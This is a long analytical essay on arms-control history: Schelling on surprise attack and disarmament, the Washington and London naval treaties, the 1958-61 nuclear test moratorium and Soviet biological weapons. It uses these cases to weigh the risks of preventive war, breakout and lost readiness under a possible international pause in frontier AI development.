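In *Preventive War*, Levy finds that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a strike when they cross an important threshold, especially the acquisition of nuclear weapons. He cites Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and the later strikes on Iran fit the pattern. In an unrestricted AI race, models follow one another without any single release marking an obvious threshold, but a treaty banning training runs above a certain size would create one. That would make it easier for governments to agree that someone had cheated,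 and it may also make it easier for one of them to justify an attack.

### The burglar downstairs

A government might also strike because it fears that its rival is about to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asked whether two small fears could reinforce each other until they caused a war neither side wanted.

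In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for each, both choose to wait, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If it is 80%, both attack at once. The tipping point is 50%, and it would fall to 10% if a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9 and being taken by surprise −0.9.

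Fears of attack do not build on each other, at least between rational players. Whether striking first is justified depends on how large the basic danger is, not on guesses about what the other side thinks. Fearon notes that Powell later argued that rational adversaries would not fall into a spiral of fear.

Schelling did find conditions under which each side's fear of attack would grow. People may shoot because they are nervous, and each can see the other getting more nervous. A cabinet may decide by vote, so that each new alarm persuades a few more ministers to vote for an attack. Even a calm government has to rely on a warning system that makes mistakes. If it adjusts the system to miss fewer real attacks, it will get more false alarms, any of which may lead it to attack. Its rival then has more to fear and adjusts its own system the same way.

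During a pause, an intelligence agency under orders to miss fewer hidden AI projects will also wrongly report more innocent ones. If its government sabotages one of those, the rival may move its remaining chips underground to protect them, which would look the same as hiding them. Schelling saw a related problem with missile inspections, since knowing where the missiles are makes them easier to attack.

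He thought each side could gain by making its rival feel safer, and compared the two to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By that reasoning, the United States might want to pay for the equipment China uses to monitor American data centres.

Schelling also distinguished between inspections that detect cheating and inspections that let a government prove its innocence. In ordinary times, inspectors look for signs of cheating and are satisfied if they find none. In a crisis, finding none isn't enough, because the accused government needs to show quickly what a particular building is for. He therefore recommended more inspectors and better communications than the agreement normally required.

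### A disarmed world

In the early 1960s, Schelling argued, partly in work with the political scientist Morton Halperin, that smaller arsenals can be more dangerous. Suppose that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile has a 50% chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A modest hidden stock or a quick burst of production could therefore be enough for a successful first strike when arsenals are small, while a cheater would have to hide or build a much larger force when they are large.

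In the passages of *Arms and Influence* (1966) reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling argues that even if two countries disarmed completely, a difference in how quickly they could rearm might be decisive, whether rearming took days or months. The first to obtain a few dozen megatons would expect to dominate the other. A war would become a race to rearm in which each side tried to destroy the other's nuclear facilities, if necessary with saboteurs and ordinary explosives. Schelling doubts that an international force could stop a major power from rearming, because few would believe the force's threat to use nuclear weapons for that purpose.

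Schelling still held this view four decades later. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He thought every responsible government would keep some, since it would have to assume that the others were doing so. He concluded that it would be "a nervous world", in which a dozen or more countries would have plans for rebuilding their weapons at short notice and lists of their rivals' facilities to attack first.

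The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to Schelling that countries would have given up nuclear weapons only after coming to think them of little use in war, and would also have set up a way to respond quickly to violations with conventional forces. They would therefore be less eager to rebuild their arsenals than Schelling supposed, and less frightened when a rival seemed to be doing so. This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that most of the problem has already been solved. The United States and China could sign an AI pause while remaining bitter rivals, and fear of superintelligence might be the only thing they agreed about.

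A pause in frontier AI development would resemble Schelling's disarmed world in several ways. Nobody would forget how to build the technology, and unless the parties destroyed their chips, they would keep most of what they needed to resume. In 2009 Schelling suggested that asking whether a country "has" the bomb means asking how many weapons it could produce, and by when. Breakout time applies the same idea to AI. A prudent government would also keep its researchers together and its data centres ready in case the pause collapsed, and its rival would find it hard to tell those precautions from the start of a breakout. Schelling made the same point about 1914, when countries prepared to defend themselves by taking the same steps they would take to attack.

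But a government that broke an AI pause would still face its rivals' existing armies and nuclear weapons. In Schelling's disarmed world, the first country to rebuild a bomb has no rival that can retaliate with one. A government that cheated on an AI pause would be exposed to retaliation throughout its project, unless the system it was building could eventually defeat a nuclear deterrent. It would also be less sure what it would gain. The effects of a few dozen megatons are well understood, whereas the next generation of AI might bring a decisive lead, a minor improvement or a system that its makers can't control.

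AI work is also harder to hide than nuclear work, because a bomb's worth of plutonium fits in a freezer, while training a better model takes thousands of chips. Schelling estimated that India could assemble nuclear weapons within a few weeks, whereas the breakouts in the earlier examples took a year or more. A longer breakout gives other governments more time to detect it and try responses short of war.

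The missile arithmetic may even be reversed for AI. Large missile forces made cheating harder because a few extra missiles changed very little. A pause at a high level of AI capability could make cheating easier, because a cheater's systems would need less further progress before they could improve themselves. In this respect, an early pause is safer than a late one. A late pause would have to rely more on faster inspections and on better defences, which advanced AI might help to provide.

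### Do governments act on their windows?

All of this assumes that leaders attack when they calculate that striking first is better than waiting. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984) questions that assumption and is the standard reference for the view that states often let such windows pass. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, yet it did not attack. In 1994 it seriously debated striking North Korea's nuclear facilities but did not.

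Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that windows of vulnerability do cause wars, because they tempt declining states to fight while they can and make agreements with rising states look worthless. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is a common example. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, went further and claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

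The two camps are partly counting different things. Taylor started with wars and looked for preventive motives, while Lebow started with windows and asked how many led to war. Both could be right. If a window raised the annual chance of war from 1% to 5%, war would be five times as likely, but 95% of those years would still pass without war.

Wars that look preventive usually had other causes too. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to resist, and Fearon agrees that this made them more willing to risk war. Russia could not have reassured them by promising to stay out of the Balkans, because nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. But the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause the war. He cites Levy, who thought that this motive is rarely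 enough.

Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a similarly mixed case. Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, which shows that a government may go to war without expecting an easy victory. Fearon puts much of the blame for the war on Russian leaders, who were so sure of Japan's weakness that they refused to compromise.

This record suggests that suspicion during an AI pause would not usually lead to war between major powers. Iraq and Syria could not retaliate with nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their reactors, whereas China and the United States both could. Over a century of crises, many leaders also saw their chance to strike slipping away and chose not to attack. The record is weaker evidence about sabotage, which is far less risky for the attacker.

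The American restraint of the late 1940s is the most reassuring of these cases, though an imperfect guide to AI. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it kept its own arsenal and could still deter an attack. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might believe that it was about to lose its ability to deter an attack.

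## What did the naval building holiday of 1922 to 1936 do to the balance of power?

From 1922 to 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan almost completely stopped building battleships, which most admirals regarded as the decisive weapon. The Americans and the Japanese had plans for war against each other throughout, and everyone knew the earliest date the agreement could end. This makes the building holiday one of the closest precedents for an AI pause. Five years after the holiday ended, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, partly because its leaders expected their navy to fall further behind every year.

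### Churchill's offers to Germany

The idea of a "naval holiday" came from an earlier naval race. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Germany launched 17. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the British navy, told Parliament that if Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. He made similar offers in March and October 1913, under which Britain would drop four ships and Germany two. He estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

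In ship numbers, Germany had little to lose from a holiday. Five ships to three was close to the existing ratio, and without a holiday Britain would add another two ships to its lead. But German leaders saw the offer as a trick to stop their fleet growing, and they wanted a political understanding with Britain before discussing limits (Maurer 2014). The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Admiral Tirpitz, the navy secretary, feared that the proposal would help his opponents in the German parliament cut his budget. He had also spent his career trying to rival Britain at sea, and a competitor that still hopes to catch up has little reason to accept a freeze.

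Another objection was that a holiday might put German shipbuilders out of work. In March 1913, the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) relayed a suspicion in some Berlin newspapers that Churchill only wanted time for British yards to clear their backlog. German yards were short of orders and would have to close. If so, Germany could not have resumed building as soon as Britain when the holiday ended.

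British officials were no more trusting. Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought it highly dangerous to negotiate arms limits with "so unscrupulous an adversary".

### The Washington bargain

By 1921 three of the victors of the First World War were starting a new naval arms race. Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. President Harding invited the naval powers to Washington. According to a history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he planned to talk "sweetly and patiently" at first and threaten a race if that failed. The other powers had reason to listen because the United States could outbuild any of them if Congress would pay for it.

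The treaty they signed in February 1922 set these ceilings:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited Japan to 60% of the American tonnage in capital ships and aircraft carriers. It also barred the parties from starting new capital ships for ten years, except for two British ships and a few that France and Italy could begin from 1927. Later battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

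The United States gave up 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Of the American ships, eleven were still under construction, four were dreadnoughts (the modern type of battleship) and fifteen were older (Walsh 1944, *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*). The governments had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships useless for war and another year to finish scrapping them. They therefore destroyed the ships they could most easily have used to break out of the treaty.

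The treaty had no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others when it started a replacement ship and how large the ship would be. This worked fairly well because a battleship took three or four years to build and a hull that size was hard to hide, although a government could easily hide the ship's exact weight.

Japanese admirals objected to the 60% ratio. They expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific to meet them, and thought they needed 70% to beat it. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa (now Taiwan) or several island chains. The ban did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet would have to fight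 near Japan without a well-equipped base nearby, which made Japan's position there stronger than the 60% ratio alone would have. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Katō also valued mutual limits because they would shrink the American fleet too.

The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936. Any party could leave by giving two years' notice, and its departure would end the treaty for all of them.

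In 1930 the powers met again in London and signed a treaty, which the naval history site NavWeaps reprints as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got almost 70% of American strength in these smaller ships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. As a concession, the Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers late. Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers would therefore peak at about 72% in 1935, shortly before the treaties came up for renewal, and then decline until 1938.

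Prime Minister Hamaguchi defended the compromise in Tokyo by arguing that Japan could not win the naval race that would follow if the talks failed. He won with the Emperor's help. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of the wound. Admiral Katō Kanji, the leading opponent of the treaties, had wanted a 70% ratio all along. He then spent several years driving the treaties' supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

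### Cruisers, carriers and empty allowances

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It only required that each ship stay below 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches. Navies soon treated this maximum as the normal size for a heavy cruiser. According to Walsh, a senator who campaigned for a larger American navy, Japan had laid down or funded 125 new warships by January 1929, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11. Counting ships rather than tonnage made the other countries' programmes sound more alarming. By tonnage, Britain laid down almost twice as much as the United States and Japan combined in the treaty's early years.

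The treaty also allowed the three largest navies to convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and aircraft from both ships later attacked Pearl Harbor. In limiting battleships, which admirals in 1922 considered the decisive weapon, the treaty unintentionally encouraged the development of carriers, one of the weapons that later replaced them.

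The parties also improved their older battleships. They could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. Japan began such work on the battlecruiser *Haruna* in 1924 and later modernised her three sister ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

Some governments broke the rules. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded 11,000 tons, at least 10% over the limit, and several Japanese heavy cruisers were also overweight. France started one battleship in 1935 and another in December 1936 that took it beyond its allowance for new tonnage. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had signed an agreement in 1935 that set aside the limits on Germany's navy. None of these violations gave any country a decisive lead, but France's reply shows how one departure from the rules could help excuse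 another.

A larger imbalance arose legally, because the United States built almost no warships for a decade. At the end of 1933 it had 372 warships, but 288 of them were past the age at which the treaties allowed replacement. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) puts the country's modern ships at 708,550 tons, about 60% of its treaty allowance of 1,186,000. Walsh says the other powers kept their navies at treaty strength.

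A bill to build up to the treaty limits passed the Senate in 1932 but died in the House. In 1933 Roosevelt used $238 million from relief funds to build 32 ships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which approved building up to the limits and, according to *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*, authorised 102 ships over eight years. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) insisted that it was not a law for building "a single additional United States warship", because Congress still had to vote the money. But the government was already spending money on ships, and at about that time Time's *ARMY & NAVY* reported six times as much naval tonnage under construction in the United States as in Japan.

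The United States had stayed so far below its treaty limits that building up to them looked like rearmament. While Congress neglected the navy, Japan's actual strength had been more than 60% of America's, and that share would now fall without anyone violating the treaties. This probably made the 60% ratio harder to defend in Tokyo, although Katō Kanji had begun campaigning against it much earlier.

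### Japan leaves

Japan gave notice to terminate the treaty on 29 December 1934, as the treaty allowed, after the other powers refused its request to give notice jointly. Its ambassador's message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to fixed ratios and said that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. A State Department telegram also warned against blaming Japan for doing what it had "a legal right to do".

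Two months before the notice, the Japanese navy had begun design studies for what became the *Yamato*. The treaty banned building such a ship but not designing one. Lengerer and Ahlberg's *Capital ships of the Imperial Japanese Navy, 1868-1945* presents the design as a response to the American advantage in numbers. Japan had concluded that it could not improve on the ratio once a race began, so it wanted each of its ships to be better than any American one. The *Yamato* carried nine 18.1-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit.

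In January 1936 Japan walked out of another conference in London after the Americans and British refused to give it a fleet as large as theirs. Few people were alarmed, and the Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!" The American and British governments both thought they could win one.

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan that March. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but what became known as the escalator clause let members raise their own limits if a country outside the treaty built larger ships. Another provision restored the 16-inch gun if Japan had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937.

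The major naval powers had prepared for the Washington treaty's expiry. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after it ended. The United States followed in October, and Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November. The Japanese navy hid its new ships behind screens and officially described their guns as 16-inch. According to NavWeaps, the American attaché in Tokyo had reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. In early 1938 the three treaty powers asked Japan whether it was exceeding 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and in June they used the escalator clause to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons.

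The clause did let the members respond together without abandoning their agreement, but they were responding to a ship much smaller than the one Japan was building, and more than three years had passed since Japan gave notice. Japan had successfully concealed its breakout, but this mattered little in the end because battleships were losing their importance. The *Yamato* entered service days after Pearl Harbor and had little effect on the war before carrier aircraft sank it in 1945.

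### Who could start again?

Britain found it hard to resume building battleships. It had started two in December 1922 under its treaty exemption and then none for fourteen years. Shipyards could survive on cruisers and merchant ships, at least until the Depression, but merchant ships don't need thick armour or heavy guns. The companies that made armour and guns merged or left the business, and the number of British armour makers fell from five in 1914 to three by the 1930s. Shipbuilders also formed a company in 1930 to buy and close surplus yards. Two of the yards that closed, Beardmore's at Dalmuir and Palmers' at Jarrow, had built the *Ramillies* and the *Resolution*, two of the battleships the treaty let Britain keep.

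Armour was one of the bottlenecks in rearmament. In 1938 the British navy ordered some from Czechoslovakia because British suppliers could not make enough. Guns took so long to produce that Britain had to order them for its new battleships before it knew whether Japan would accept the 14-inch limit. Britain could not then switch from 14-inch guns, while the United States could wait for Japan's answer and fit 16-inch ones. The first of the new British ships, *King George V*, joined the fleet in December 1940, more than a year after the war in Europe had begun.

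The treaty was only partly to blame. The Depression destroyed the market for merchant ships, and British governments assumed in their planning until 1932 that no major war would come for ten years. They could also have paid armour makers to keep more of their plant ready. But fourteen years without battleship orders would have hurt those firms even in a strong economy.

The United States and Japan had gone even longer without starting a battleship. Japan, however, had state arsenals such as Kure, which made guns and armour as well as ships and built the *Yamato*. American yards took about three and a half years to build their first new battleship, which was not much faster than the British, but they could draw on a far larger economy and build many more ships at the same time. The treaty had limited ships but not industrial capacity, and the balance of power after 1936 depended on that capacity.

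### What Japanese planners expected in 1941

In May 1938 Congress approved a naval increase of about 23%, its first beyond the old treaty limits. In July 1940, a month after France surrendered to Germany, the Two-Ocean Navy Act provided for roughly 70% more tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers, so that the United States could fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once.

Japanese planners expected their navy to fall further behind the American navy each year. In late 1941 it had about 70% of American tonnage, or 75% if they left out ships unfit for battle. They expected 65% in 1942, about 50% in 1943 and 30% or less in 1944. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, an account that Japanese authorities prepared for the Americans after the war, explains the reasoning. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had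 less than 320,000. Japanese planners thought their yards would struggle to build even 200,000 tons a year, and could build at most 300,000 with the support of the whole economy. American yards could build at least three times as much as Japan's, and perhaps five or six times as much if they tried.

The gap in aircraft was wider. The Japanese navy expected to receive 4,000 planes in 1942, while the American army and navy together would get 47,900. The planners still thought the United States could replace its losses seven or eight times as fast as Japan, even after allowing for the length of American supply lines and the needs of other theatres.

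These forecasts shaped the debate in Tokyo that November. Navy Minister Shimada thought the navy had a very good chance in the opening battles but could not be confident from the third year of the war. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the navy's general staff, said the chances were good if war began in early December. The army's chief of staff, Sugiyama, told the Emperor's conference on 5 November that each day of delay would put Japan at a greater disadvantage, because Japan could not keep pace with American armament, the defences of the Philippines were improving, and by spring Japan might also have to fight the Soviet Union.

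This is the reasoning of a declining power in Fearon's model. The falling ratio does much to explain why Japan attacked when it did, but it is a less convincing explanation of why Japan wanted war at all. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had occupied southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands responded by cutting off most of its trade, including almost all its imported oil. Japan's oil reserves would last two years at most, and the Americans would not sell it more until it left China and Indochina. Shimada himself preferred a diplomatic solution if Japan could be sure of getting one. Without the embargo, Japanese leaders might have watched their ratio fall and done nothing, as declining powers often have.

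### Did the treaty create the danger or postpone it?

The case against the treaty starts with Guam. In 1919 an American army and navy board recommended a first-class naval base there, strong enough to resist any attack. The treaty ended the plan. In 1938 another board, under Admiral Hepburn, found the island "practically defenseless" and said that a strong fleet base would make the Philippines practically immune to a major attack. Japan took Guam within days of Pearl Harbor and conquered the Philippines the following spring.

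But the ban expired at the end of 1936, and the United States still did not fortify Guam. In February 1939 the House voted 205 to 168 against spending even $5 million on its harbour. Admiral Leahy, the head of the navy, estimated that a really safe base would cost about $200 million. Congress refused the smaller sum even after Japan had invaded China, so it probably would not have provided the larger one in the peaceful 1920s. A fortress at Guam, some 1,500 miles from Tokyo, might also have given Japan a reason to attack earlier.

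Walsh also complained more broadly that the treaty had "lulled" Americans into neglecting their navy, and Congress did build far less than the treaty allowed. But the public was already tired of naval spending before the conference met, and Congress would probably never have finished the huge wartime programme that the treaty cancelled. If Congress had lost interest while Japan went on building, Japan might have ended up with well over 60% of American battleship strength. The treaty may therefore have left the United States stronger relative to Japan than no treaty would have.

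Britain's lost armour plants are better evidence that a pause can leave a country vulnerable. Britain's main European rivals were building modern battleships by the mid-1930s, and Britain needed years to recover its skill in making armour. This slowed British rearmament but didn't give Germany control of the sea, because Britain entered the war with far more battleships than Germany.

The timing of Japan's decline points to the other reading, that the treaty delayed a race and the danger came from the treaty's end. The treaty gave Japan 60% of American strength in capital ships. In 1941, with no treaty, Japanese planners expected to have 30% of American naval strength by 1944. Katō Kanji's faction considered the treaty ratio an insult, but it was twice what they could expect from open competition. Hamaguchi had warned of this in 1930, and he was right. During the war the United States built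 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589.

Japan's leaders still chose to leave the naval treaties, even though Japan had the most to lose from their end. By the mid-1930s they cared about equal status as well as security, their navy had silenced the people who best understood the shipbuilding arithmetic, and some of them hoped that superior ships could make up for having fewer of them.

It is harder to say whether the delay made the eventual crisis worse. In a 1922 race, Japan would have faced the same American industry, but its governments were more inclined to compromise then. By 1936 militarists had far more power in Tokyo. However, the steepest part of Japan's expected decline came from the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which Congress passed because Germany had conquered France. The United States would probably have built that fleet even without the naval treaties.

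The treaty seems to have delayed a shift in power that American industry could have brought about at almost any time after 1918. It did not reduce the gap in industrial strength, so much changed once it ended. An AI agreement would carry the same risk if it let a weaker country keep a larger share of the world's frontier compute than it could win in open competition. That country would be safest while the limits held and might be most tempted to attack soon after they ended.

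## What happened when limits on nuclear tests, biological weapons and Iranian enrichment failed?

The naval treaties ended on a date everyone knew, and the ships they limited took years to build. Later arms limits often lacked these protections. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing at two days' notice. It also secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while agreeing to ban such weapons, and Western governments didn't learn how large the programme was until 1989. American negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Less than five years after the United States left the deal, the Pentagon estimated that Iran would need about twelve days.

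### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the testing stopped. Moscow announced a unilateral halt in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing.

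Neither side signed a moratorium agreement. Khrushchev agreed to the date for the talks but not to a moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who had helped run the American tests. Soviet tests went on until 3 November 1958, and Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that they had continued after the talks began. After that, both sides refrained from testing. In August 1959 Washington extended its suspension to the end of the year. *Time* reported that the Soviet Union responded by promising not to test until another country did, so the United States would take the blame for going first if it resumed.

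*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) announced on 29 December that the American suspension of nuclear tests would lapse two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and promised only to announce any tests in advance. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, so Moscow could argue that another country had now tested. The pause lasted another eighteen months, mainly because neither superpower wanted to be the first to resume testing.

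It was also unclear what counted as a test. In January and February 1960, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out eight small underground safety experiments. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) describes them as a type that releases very little nuclear energy, but lists them among America's historical nuclear tests. The United States now treats such experiments as forbidden by the 1996 test ban treaty.

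Meanwhile the Geneva talks stalled over inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets at first insisted on a veto. In January 1959 the Americans produced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Burr and Montford explain that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Khrushchev wanted to keep inspectors out because, as he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

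On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence knew of the announcement in advance, but the laboratories were not ready to respond, according to an Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union set off 45 explosions in the 65 days from 1 September, including the largest ever, according to Ogle's history. For all of 1961, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) counts 59 Soviet tests and 10 American ones.

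In the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate dated 7 September, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, but that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months in case they were needed. If so, the first explosion came only about five weeks after the decision. Soviet leaders had apparently expected the United States to resume first. When it did not, they went ahead, partly because their military wanted tests and partly to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin.

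President Kennedy approved underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests took much longer. Kennedy announced in November that preparations were under way, approved the tests on 2 March 1962 and set them for late April, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. Some of the delay was political, because Kennedy wanted scientists to study the Soviet results first and still hoped for a treaty. He also needed Britain's test site at Christmas Island, and Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing.

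But the United States had also dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. The colleagues who completed Ogle's book after his death attributed the quick underground response to luck. Skilled staff happened to be available because they had spent the moratorium on related projects, such as nuclear rockets and peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. The atmospheric teams had no such work to keep them together and found it far harder to start again.

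The pause had also hidden faults in American weapons. During the moratorium the laboratories approved some designs without testing, because they trusted their theories and computer calculations. Later tests showed that some of these weapons did not work. Ogle's editors believe that much of the arsenal would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if the moratorium had continued. They were veterans of the test programme arguing against a test ban, so their forecast may be too gloomy, but the laboratories did find the faults. Developers who spent an AI pause designing systems they were not allowed to train could become overconfident in the same way.

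### What the Soviet tests gained

Kennedy explained his decision to resume atmospheric testing in a broadcast, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority, but that another series might endanger the American deterrent if the United States made no progress of its own. He was justifying American tests, so he had no reason to understate the Soviet gains. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had found that the Soviet Union was catching up.

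In August 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff compared American and Soviet nuclear forces in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They judged the Soviet Union to be ahead in the most powerful weapons, about level in medium-sized ones and somewhat behind in smaller ones. But given the number of weapons on each side and the means of delivering them, they thought the United States was clearly better able to fight a strategic nuclear war. The technical advantage the Soviet Union had gained in the most powerful weapons was nothing close to a decisive lead, because larger bombs could not protect it from the weapons the United States already had.

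### The promise to stay ready

Kennedy said in the broadcast that the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Some people had suggested another pause, with the laboratories kept ready to test. Kennedy replied that his administration had studied this and found it impossible, because a free country could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never happen. In January 1963, he postponed some underground tests during new talks but again ruled out an indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

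The treaty that the three governments signed that August avoided the problem by allowing tests underground, where the two sides had never agreed on inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Joint Chiefs supported it on the understanding that the United States would keep testing underground, maintain strong laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. They thought that with these four safeguards, secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the military balance.

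They were more worried that the Soviet Union might suddenly abandon the treaty and begin a long series of tests, as it had in 1961. A party could withdraw on three months' notice, less than half the time the United States had needed to resume atmospheric testing. But they worried most that "euphoria in the West" would make people less vigilant and less willing to pay for defence.

The worry that the United States would lose its readiness to resume atmospheric tests proved justified. At first the Air Force kept special aircraft for test work, and laboratory staff took part in regular exercises. But as new atmospheric tests came to seem unlikely, the money went to other programmes, equipment decayed and experienced people left. By 1975 the Air Force had withdrawn its support, and President Ford had deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Readiness for underground tests declined later.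 The United States stopped full-scale testing in 1992, and a directive the following year required only that it be able to resume within two to three years. In 2020 Steeves doubted that the country could carry out any of the more complex kinds of test in that time.

The safeguard lapsed even though its supporters remembered 1961 and had powerful allies in Congress. An AI pause would probably face the same problem if it lasted many years. A government might begin with a team and a data centre ready to restart, then lose both as it spent each year's budget on more urgent needs. If its rival kept its own team together, the rival would be better prepared to restart, even though neither had cheated.

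### Was the moratorium worth it?

The moratorium left the United States unprepared when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Without it, the United States would have kept its test sites running, and a new Soviet series would have surprised nobody. But both countries would also have had almost three more years of tests, and nobody can be sure which would have gained more. In March 1958, Bethe and other scientists advising Eisenhower expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, and thought a ban would preserve important advantages. The moratorium probably helped the American position for most of its duration and harmed it at the end.

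The pause in testing also reduced fallout while it lasted, although some of the tests were only delayed. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That was well above the mid-1950s average, but both had also hurried to finish tests before the pause began. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was willing to accept imperfect inspection because he thought the United States would be in greater danger without a test ban than with one.

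### A secret biological weapons programme

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had proposed an international ban that would have included inspections and prohibited research. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators dropped both. The resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

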